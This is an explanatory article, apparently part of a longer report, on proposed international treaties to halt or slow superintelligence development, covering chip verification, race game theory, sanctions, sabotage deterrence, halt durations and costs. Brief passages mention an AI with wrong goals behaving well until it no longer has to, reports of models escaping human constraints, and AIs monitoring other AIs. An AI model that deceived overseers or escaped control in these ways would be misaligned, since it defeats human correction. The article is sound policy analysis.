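Making the checks reliable would be harder. A request for help with a biological weapon usually looks suspicious, but much of AI research is ordinary programming and mathematics. Someone who asks a model to speed up a matrix calculation may be working on a video game. A determined user could divide a project into harmless-looking pieces or disguise its purpose. A company would also have to prove to foreign inspectors that it was checking every conversation, which Scher expects to be much harder than the checking itself.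 Its customers might object too, since governments could use the same system to look for political opinions.

Governments could instead restrict which models the chips may run. Inspectors would approve only models that can't do AI research or that reliably refuse to. Nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and users often find ways around refusals. The chips would also have to show which model they were running. The nearest precedent is the software that film and music companies use to prevent copying, and it has a poor record.

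Another option is to keep future models from learning the necessary skills. Scher gives the example of limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Programming is one of the main things customers pay for, so this rule would be expensive. It also wouldn't affect models that already exist. Governments could tell a company to delete one, but they couldn't be sure it had complied. Barnett's 2026 paper explains that developers routinely make many copies of a model during training, and that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive.

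All of these checks depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Anyone may keep 16 H100s unmonitored. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, so together they have 1.28 terabytes, enough to hold one of those terabyte-sized models. A secret group could use the chips to run an AI researcher around the clock and to test its ideas on a small scale.

The technical body could lower the limit to eight chips, or limit memory as well as speed. Eight H100s fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of that size in the world. The drafters had hoped to avoid the problem by stopping before any model could do much research. If Anthropic's estimate is even roughly right, a treaty signed now would need rules for inference from the start.

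## Would rival governments agree, and what could they do to those who refuse?

The draft treaty requires the United States and China to run it together, but neither government has proposed anything like it. Whether they ever will depends on what each hopes to gain by racing, how likely it thinks a disaster is, and what it expects the other to do.

### An illustrative race between two states

Suppose two states can each race to build superintelligence or stop. The numbers here are invented. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, so if both race and each wins half the time, racing is worth 50 to each before counting the risk of disaster. If both stop, each gets 20 from existing AI and from not having to compete. If one or both race, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which each state loses 1,000.

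A state that races alone can expect 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 100 − 1,100*p*. If both race, each can expect 50 − 1,050*p*. A state that stops while its rival races wins nothing and still shares the risk of disaster, so it can expect −1,000*p*.

A joint stop is stable only if neither state gains by cheating, which requires

20 > 100 − 1,100*p*, or *p* > 80/1,100 ≈ 7.3%

Both states would already prefer a joint stop to a joint race once *p* passes 30/1,050, or about 2.9%. Between that figure and the earlier one, though, each would still have a reason to cheat.

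If a rival is already racing, racing beats stopping by 50 − 50*p*, where *p* is the probability of disaster, so racing is better unless disaster is certain. A government that puts the risk at 20% expects to lose 160 by racing and 200 by stopping alone, so it would race even though it was terrified of the result.

| Chance of disaster | Both stop | Race alone | Stop alone | Both race | How sure a state must be that its rival will stop |
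|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 89 | −10 | 39.5 | Certainty is not enough |
| 5% | 20 | 45 | −50 | −2.5 | Certainty is not enough |
| 10% | 20 | −10 | −100 | −55 | 60% |
| 20% | 20 | −120 | −200 | −160 | 22% |

At 10%, a state that stops gains 30 if its rival also stops and loses 45 if the rival doesn't, so stopping makes sense only if the state is at least 60% sure the rival will stop too.

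Rival governments will therefore hold back only if both are worried and each knows that the other is. If one government puts the risk at 20% but knows that its rival puts it at 1%, it will race because it expects the rival to.

Verification makes each state more confident that its rival is complying and reduces the gain from cheating. If inspectors catch nine in ten cheats early enough for the other side to start racing, the 7.3% threshold falls to about 3.3%. It can't fall below 2.9%, because at lower risks both governments would rather race than stop.

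The most doubtful assumption is that a second racer adds no danger. If one careful racer runs a 10% risk and two hurried ones run a 20% risk, a state whose rival is already racing expects to lose 160 if it joins and 100 if it stays out. People who want their own country to stop first often believe something like this, while those who want it to win usually believe that their own developers are more careful than the rival's.

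### What people were asking for in December 2026

In October 2025 more than 700 public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable and the public accepts it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) names the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice among them. These five span an unusual range of politics, but none was running a government or a leading AI company.

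People inside the companies have asked for less. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 AI company employees urged the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and he wanted democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together. He also wanted coordination with China on safety while the United States kept its export controls.

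In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, including by setting a minimum wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Scher and colleagues quote his earlier estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. In the two-state example, a risk that high would make a joint stop stable. But Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first.

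Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Both critics distrust a company that asks for limits while it is ahead, although they want opposite things from the government.

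Companies that try to slow down together also risk breaking competition law. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI division of Musk's SpaceX. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A law ordering every company to slow down would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing with one another.

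### What governments have agreed

President Trump has called worries about AI safety a hoax and said that a "high IQ" president is the only guardrail needed, according to *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (TechSpot, 2026). On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

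A few days earlier, the United States and China had set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, but the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, where the Chinese government writes "AI". Negotiators of a treaty on superintelligence in the narrower sense would first have to agree on what the term means.

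Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They have not committed to slowing development.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on one limit, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They did not settle their dispute over AI chips and export controls.

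The same month, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But publishing an essay requires little commitment, and Chinese companies are still building better models. Xi's officials would also have to weigh the warning against the American president's public statements that there is nothing to fear. If they believe him, the example suggests they should expect America to race.

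Other governments have tried to act without the United States and China. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework with independent oversight.

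Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They propose reaching the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and the new incident channel could serve as one of these. If the two governments used it honestly, both would see some of the same frightening evidence, which might lead them to share a belief about the risk. But nothing obliges either government to report an incident that would embarrass it.

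### When only some countries stop

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the next closest developer would catch up in only about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about anyone else, catching up would take perhaps a couple of years. Both figures are for reaching today's frontier, and nobody knows how far superintelligence is beyond that.

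Six months could still be useful to somebody with a plan for it, such as finishing a safety test or negotiating, but it is far too short to solve the control problem, which the drafters think might take decades. Two governments that had stopped would have a couple of years to bring in everybody else, and during that time they would control or influence most of the supply of chips.

The drafters expect most countries to join willingly once they understand the danger. The two leaders could also offer them security and access to computing. For countries that still refused, the treaty provides for export controls, visa bans and economic sanctions, followed by unspecified action to disrupt their AI projects.

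### Denying chips and imposing sanctions

Export denial would come first because it takes little effort and few countries make the necessary equipment. It should work best against a medium-sized country with no advanced chip factories, which could run the chips it already had but would struggle to replace them or build a much larger data centre.

The United States already restricts exports of AI chips to China, the country whose agreement it would need most. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on these chips among the threats to the present goodwill. Amodei wants to keep the controls while coordinating with China. That is possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union restricted trade with each other while negotiating over nuclear weapons, but it gives China reason to suspect that a treaty would preserve an American lead. Lifting the controls before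 China had accepted inspections would also be risky, because China would keep the chips if the talks failed.

Sanctions go further and damage a country's whole economy. In the two-state example, a government that puts the risk of disaster at 2% expects to gain 78 by racing alone and 20 from a joint stop. Changing its mind would take a penalty of at least 58, more than half the value of winning. At a risk of 5%, a penalty of 25 would be enough. So sanctions can persuade a government that is not quite worried enough to stop, but are unlikely to persuade one that sees no danger and expects winning to make it rich enough to ignore them.

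The historical record is also discouraging. The economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged about a third of the sanctions they studied to be at least partly successful. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 of their successes and accepted only five, because in most of the others the target had yielded to force or had not really given in. Both counts probably understate the effect of sanctions, since they leave out governments that back down when sanctions are merely threatened. Sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal, but North Korea has kept building nuclear weapons despite being under United Nations sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006.

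### What force delays

Governments have several times attacked a rival's research directly. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had started operating. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had no determined weapons programme before the attack and started a secret one because of it. The attack also pushed Iraqi scientists towards enriching uranium with calutrons, a slower and harder route than making plutonium in a reactor. Israel therefore gained time, and Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, but the attack also made Iraq want a bomb more and gave it a reason to hide the work.

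Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz without an air strike. It got into the plant's controls and changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. It is perhaps the closest real weapon to Liu's sophons, though it sabotaged machines rather than physics research. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, and security researchers identified the worm in 2010. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. Once the engineers knew the cause, they could clean their computers and install new centrifuges.

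The Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 did much more physical damage. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. Inspectors still can't visit the bombed sites, so nobody outside Iran can now determine how long the delay was. The strikes did not end the conflict, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began another war against Iran.

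In each case the attackers destroyed equipment, but most of the knowledge survived. Israel has also assassinated Iranian nuclear scientists, though Iran had trained others. The target's recovery time depended mainly on how hard the equipment was to replace. The attacks also made later inspection harder.

Air strikes on a data centre would follow the same pattern. They could destroy tens of thousands of chips, but copies of the models would survive elsewhere, and so would most of the researchers. The delay might last months if the owner could buy new chips, but it could be much longer if the rest of the world refused to sell any. Scher and colleagues think that a country starting with no AI chips and no industry to make them might take a decade or more to build what it needed. Force would therefore work best against countries that depend on others for chips, when those others also refuse to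 sell to them.

Iraq and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both have them, so bombing is not a realistic way for either to enforce a treaty on the other.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some analysts think sabotage could keep even the great powers in check without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They reason that if one state comes close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals will interfere. The rivals might start by spying, then secretly sabotage training runs, and then attack power supplies or data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to spend a fortune on a project that others would wreck. To keep the arrangement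 stable, the three recommend that states warn one another how they would respond and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack need not kill many people.

MAIM has one advantage over a treaty because deterrence can work between states that disagree completely about whether AI might escape control. In the two-state example, both governments have to fear a disaster before they will stop. Under MAIM, a government that thinks superintelligence is perfectly safe might still threaten sabotage, only because it fears losing the race.

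On the other hand, each state has to see what its rivals are doing without their permission. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher doubt that a similar situation would last. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough for foreign governments to spy on the projects and sabotage them. Today's projects use many thousands of chips and may be exposed enough for this, but smaller or better hidden ones would not be. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war in such a world as high and the danger of losing control of AI as medium.

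RAND Corporation analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected in 2025 to the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state under MAIM has to strike first, based on an estimate of how far a rival's research has got. There is no agreed sign that a project has become too dangerous, and governments have been badly wrong about foreign weapons programmes before, notably in Iraq in 2003. A state that has been sabotaged may also start again in a deeper bunker, as Iraq in effect did after Osirak.

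Secret sabotage also cannot deter a victim who doesn't know about it. While Iranian engineers thought their centrifuges were just unreliable, Stuxnet slowed them down but could not discourage them. Once the victim discovers the sabotage, it may act as a deterrent, but the victim can then repair the weakness it exploited and may want revenge.

### Could American restraint be believed?

A country that fears losing the AI race might attack sooner if it thinks the winner will destroy it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could prevent this by promising never to use powerful AI to threaten another state's survival, even if it became able to. Their proposal would let American development continue, so it is an alternative to a halt.

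The two-state example shows why such a promise might matter. If the winner may crush the loser, losing might be scored as −100 instead of 0. At a 10% risk of disaster, a state would then have to be 75% sure that its rival will stop before it will stop too, up from 60%. A believable promise of mercy would bring that figure back down.

It is very hard to make the promise believable. Political scientists usually look for costly signals, meaning actions that only a sincere government would take. A president could spend a great deal of money to show good faith, but an aggressive government would spend it too, because it has even more to gain from being left alone until it wins. A public vow puts the country's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and a country with overwhelming power might not care what others thought. Presidents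 are also replaced, and their intentions change once they have new power.

Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a government can recover by keeping its word. For example, the United States might place valuable assets in escrow with a third party, who would hand them over if it broke the agreement. But if AI produces enormous economic growth, a sum that looks crushing today could be trivial later.

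A stronger method would be to make the harmful act impossible, for example by building AI systems that reliably refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. Developers can't yet make refusals that reliable. Even if they could, any systems the AI helped to build would have to refuse too, and a foreign government would need proof that nobody had removed the safeguard. The same AI's ordinary scientific work might still produce a decisive weapon.

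A Chinese leader might doubt that AI can give anyone such an advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use it to destroy China. If those doubts are strong enough, several imperfect assurances together could make a preventive war seem not worth the risk. Patell and Guest suggest regular diplomacy, rules inside the American government about who may use the most powerful systems, and written principles of sovereignty for the models. They also note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a war, because it judged that safer for itself.

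A rival would be fully reassured, though, only if it knew that the United States was not hiding any powerful AI. The two researchers think this might require letting foreigners track large amounts of computing inside the country. A government that accepted such tracking would already have accepted one of the hardest parts of a treaty to halt AI.

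## How long could a halt last, and what would it cost?

The biologists who stopped their experiments in 1974 knew that a meeting the next year would reconsider the halt. The virus researchers suspended in 2025 had to wait for officials to finish a policy. Similarly, some proposed restrictions on AI would end on a set date, while others would end only when somebody solves a very hard problem.

### Four designs

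MIRI's draft treaty has no end date. It would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades.

AI 2040, by AI Futures Project, recommends Plan A and contrasts it with four alternatives. One of these, Plan S, is a near-total ban that would stop training and algorithmic research worldwide. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement compared Plan S to the Butlerian Jihad in *Dune*.

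Plan A is a slowdown in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to move nearly all their chips into data centres that both countries can audit. Companies may keep training models there, below a capability limit that the two governments raise together. The companies publish their training methods and safety techniques, but customers' conversations stay private. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses once AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and puts huge numbers of them to work on safety. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

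Amodei wants a far shorter wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next, 60 to 90 days according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside the company.

| Design | What continues | Who checks | How long | What ends it |
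|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Existing models, small training runs, some specialised AI | A joint body with American and Chinese inspectors | Possibly decades | Researchers can reliably make superintelligence safe |
| Plan S | Very little AI research | Not worked out in detail | No fixed date | People know how to go on safely |
| Plan A | Training below a shared ceiling, open research, business use | Each country audits the other's data centres | 2029 to 2040, or longer | Researchers are confident that AIs have the goals people intend |
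| Amodei's wait | Almost everything except using a much stronger model to build the next | Evaluators inside the companies, and auditors | 60 to 90 days each time | The time runs out |

Amodei's wait would change little while a new generation of models takes many months to develop, but it would matter much more if AI cut that time to a few days. A company that had to wait 60 days after each generation could develop about six generations a year, or about four if the wait were 90 days, however fast its models worked. Because the wait applies to "much stronger" models, a company could avoid it by building a series of slightly stronger ones and using each to help develop the next, unless the law counted the total improvement since the last wait.

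The other three designs end when somebody is satisfied about safety, and there is no agreed test for that. The country that expects to lead after a halt will probably find the evidence convincing sooner than its rival. Plan A would at least let the two governments practise on smaller decisions, since they have to agree every time they raise the ceiling.

The plan's last step is harder to accept. Once people are very sure they can trust the AIs, they give them what Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes control of nuclear weapons. Human leaders keep making ordinary policy. Alexander thinks waiting would then carry little danger, so people should let the AIs take until 2100 to prepare for superintelligence if the AIs wanted that long. But if the safety researchers had made a mistake, the handover might leave nobody able to correct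 it.

### How a halt could fall apart

Alexander argues that an agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, because it probably won't survive for fifty years. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but the last of them lapsed in 2026. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran after three years, under a new president who disliked it.

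A halt of twenty years would have to survive five American presidential elections. If there were a 10% chance after each one that the United States would leave, the chance of it staying for all twenty years would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. Over fifty years, with twelve elections, it would fall to 28%. If China were equally likely to leave in each of those periods, the chances that both would stay would be 35% and 8%. Nobody knows the real odds, but an agreement that is fairly reliable over one presidential term could easily fail over several generations.

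Fear would probably fade too if a halt worked, because voters would see years go by without a disaster and might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. The biologists relaxed their rules on recombinant DNA partly because no disaster had occurred, but they had also tested the bacteria. People would learn very little about superintelligence from a quiet decade under a halt, because nobody would have built one.

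Someone might cheat during a halt by training AI on hidden chips. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI has counted would be about 300,000. If these were as fast as H100s, someone who gathered them in one place could repeat Grok 4's training in under two months. The AI Futures Project still calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to build AI that could rapidly improve itself.

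Plan A and a full halt are vulnerable to secret projects in different ways. Under Plan A, the legal projects keep advancing and have far more chips, so a secret project should fall further behind, although it could save much of the work by copying their published methods. Under a full halt, a secret project would have fewer new methods to copy, but it would only have to pass a frontier that was no longer advancing.

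### Chips and ideas saved up for later

A halt that breaks down may leave the world with more chips than it had at the start. In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo said that countries that went back to racing might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute as when they stopped. AI would then improve faster, he said, than if they had never made a deal.

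Eclibra's *90 страниц против одной реплики* (2026), a Russian article on Plan A, quantifies an economist's version of this objection. Under the plan, the world's stock of AI chips still grows about a hundredfold by 2033, and each tenfold increase makes runaway AI improvement about five times faster. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it 25 times faster, shortening a one-year transition to about two weeks.

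Plan A's remedy is to destroy the chips made since the deal. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's new data centres. Or the two countries could build those data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could wreck them without killing anyone or starting a world war. Zvi calls this a version of MAIM, or deterrence by sabotage. The threat might become less believable over time. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036, and everyone else's income comes from AI. A president who ordered the destruction of China's chips would have to expect China to destroy the chips that most Americans depend on for their income.

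Nobody can destroy the ideas. If better methods kept cutting the required compute threefold a year, it would fall 59,000-fold in ten years. If restrictions on research slowed this to a tenth of the usual rate, it would fall only threefold over the same period. A treaty that limited training but not research could therefore lead to a much larger jump when it ended than one that restricted both.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller jump. Companies buy chips to make money, and they would order fewer if they could not train new models. Engineers who hadn't run a large training project for ten years would have lost some of their skill. They would also have to test ideas developed on small computers on big ones, and many of those ideas would fail. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts found no good example of a technology that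 had leapt back to its old trend after an interruption. This is some evidence that AI would not do so either, but few technologies have had an input that grew as quickly as AI chips.

Even if AI caught up completely after a halt, it would only reach the level it would have reached without one. People would still have had the extra years and whatever they learned or built in that time. But they would lose the intermediate models, in which they might have noticed problems while they were still small.

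### Medicine and growth

Someone with an incurable disease may not survive a ten-year delay in research. Nick Bostrom takes this harm seriously in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers when to build superintelligence from the point of view of people now alive. They will all die eventually if nothing changes, so he compares building it to a risky operation on a patient whose illness is otherwise fatal.

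About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent one in ten of those deaths, each year of delay would mean roughly 6 million preventable deaths, or 0.075% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If superintelligence could prevent nearly every death by curing ageing, the reduction would have to be about 0.75 points a year, or 7.5 points over a decade. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% might well believe that ten years of work could achieve that, but for someone who puts it at 5%, even removing the whole risk would not be enough. Counting future generations would make a long delay much easier to justify.

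A halt wouldn't stop all medical progress, because people would keep existing models and some specialised systems. Kokotajlo expects that even if AI stayed at its present level, its effects over twenty years would be as large as the internet's. Under MIRI's halt, people would still lose whatever more capable general models could have added.

Supporters of Plan A say it would give up much less. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and governments then cap growth at one doubling a year. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview, the initial inspection hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. But the growth comes from AIs as able as top experts, which also make the plan riskier than a full halt. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe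 at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

### What safety researchers would lose

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that people learn to make AI safe largely by building it and fixing what goes wrong. If developers stopped, safety researchers would have to study older models, and might spend years on problems that the next generation didn't have. She also expected a pause to end in a sudden jump to new models, which would leave researchers little time to learn from them.

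Kokotajlo doubts that this kind of learning is enough. A very capable AI with the wrong goals might behave well until it no longer had to, so the most important failures may not appear in tests. He also expects that developers will have to stop several times and repeat work with a different design, and he thinks three months is not nearly enough.

The disagreement affects both whether and when to stop. MIRI would stop before AI can do much research, which leaves the safety problem to people. Kokotajlo thinks people working without AI would probably fail to solve it even in ten years. He hopes that a billion expert-level AIs, thinking a hundred times faster than humans, could solve it in a few years. But researchers would then have to trust safety work done by AIs they don't yet know to be safe. Plan A would lock these AIs in guarded data centres, have AIs from other companies and countries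 watch them, and pass anything suspicious to human monitors. If the problem remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

A halt needs more surveillance when more people are able to break it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers the extreme case, a technology that would let almost anybody cause a catastrophe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have banned glass, metal and batteries, and among billions of people somebody would have wanted to destroy a city.

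Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone opposes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few people would use almost any weapon. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true. If it is, he sees four possible protections: restricting technology, changing what people want, much stronger policing, and effective world government. He thinks stopping technology in general is unrealistic, though governments might slow particular dangerous parts of it.

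Bostrom illustrates what the policing might involve with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyses the recordings in real time and flags anything suspicious to an officer, who looks at the feed and decides what to do. In *How Vulnerable Is the World?* (2021), Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe calculated that if this cost $140 per person per year, governments could watch the whole world for less than 1% of its economic output. For today's population that is about $1.1 trillion a year. Bostrom knows that a tyrant could use such a system to stay in power forever. He says the world might need it in some circumstances, but does not recommend building it now.

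A halt on AI would need nothing like this as long as frontier training requires thousands of chips. A good home computer performs perhaps 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, that would be enough in about ten years to produce a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. At tenfold a year, it would take about five. If a ban slowed research to a tenth of its old speed, those times would grow to about 100 and 50 years. Inspectors would eventually have to watch people's homes as well as data centres, unless progress levels off first, which it may well do.

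### The police-state objection

Belrose and Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher unrelated to MIRI's treaty work, both warned in 2023 that a lasting worldwide ban could require something close to a global police state. In *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause*, Barnett distinguished a short pause from one with no end, which he thought would probably do more harm than good. As chips and methods improve, the authorities have to watch more people and punish more kinds of work just to keep the ban where it was. An organisation with those powers might also be reluctant to admit that the danger had passed. (Barnett has since co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, so a halt would hurt his business.)

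The AI Futures Project answers that a race would concentrate power even more. In its view, if a few companies build superintelligence first and manage to control it, a tiny group or even one person could command the world's only superintelligences for some months. Outsiders would not know what goals the developers had given these systems. Under Plan A, dozens of companies would reach the frontier, and anyone could read how they trained their models.

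This is a good argument against an unrestrained race, but it does not make a halt safe from abuse. The two dangers also depend on different guesses. The first requires one developer to get well ahead of everybody else, which has not yet happened, since the leading models are close together and open-weight models follow within months. The second requires governments to keep extending their surveillance when they could let the halt lapse. Governments often extend such powers, though the history of arms control suggests they also abandon agreements quite easily.

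The AI policy researcher Séb Krier makes a related complaint that under Plan A, "a cadre of elites" would choose which research to permit and limit the world's computing and robots. The group replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the deal creates no global central planner. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could see what they were doing. That would stop one office from controlling everything, but the United States and China would still set the ceiling together, and a company in Brazil or India would have little say in it.

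### Preparing without slowing down

Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments build their capacity to deal with AI without slowing its development. This would avoid most of the drawbacks described so far. Patients would not have to wait for better models, unused chips would not pile up, and nobody would have to monitor researchers for decades. Governments would also not need to agree on how dangerous AI is, because officials who understand it are useful however dangerous it turns out to be.

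Some of the same work would make a later halt possible. Kokotajlo lists steps the United States could take now, including building government expertise in AI, tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers. He also suggests that companies use at least 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving at most 20% for research and development. That would slow down any company that now uses a larger share for research.

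Governments may not have enough time for this approach, because recruiting specialists and writing good rules takes years, and AI companies can pay the same specialists far more. If AI progress continues at its present pace, officials could learn to inspect one generation of models just as companies replace it with the next. Officials would be better prepared to order a stop in an emergency, but they would still need the power to do so and a way to check that other countries had stopped too.
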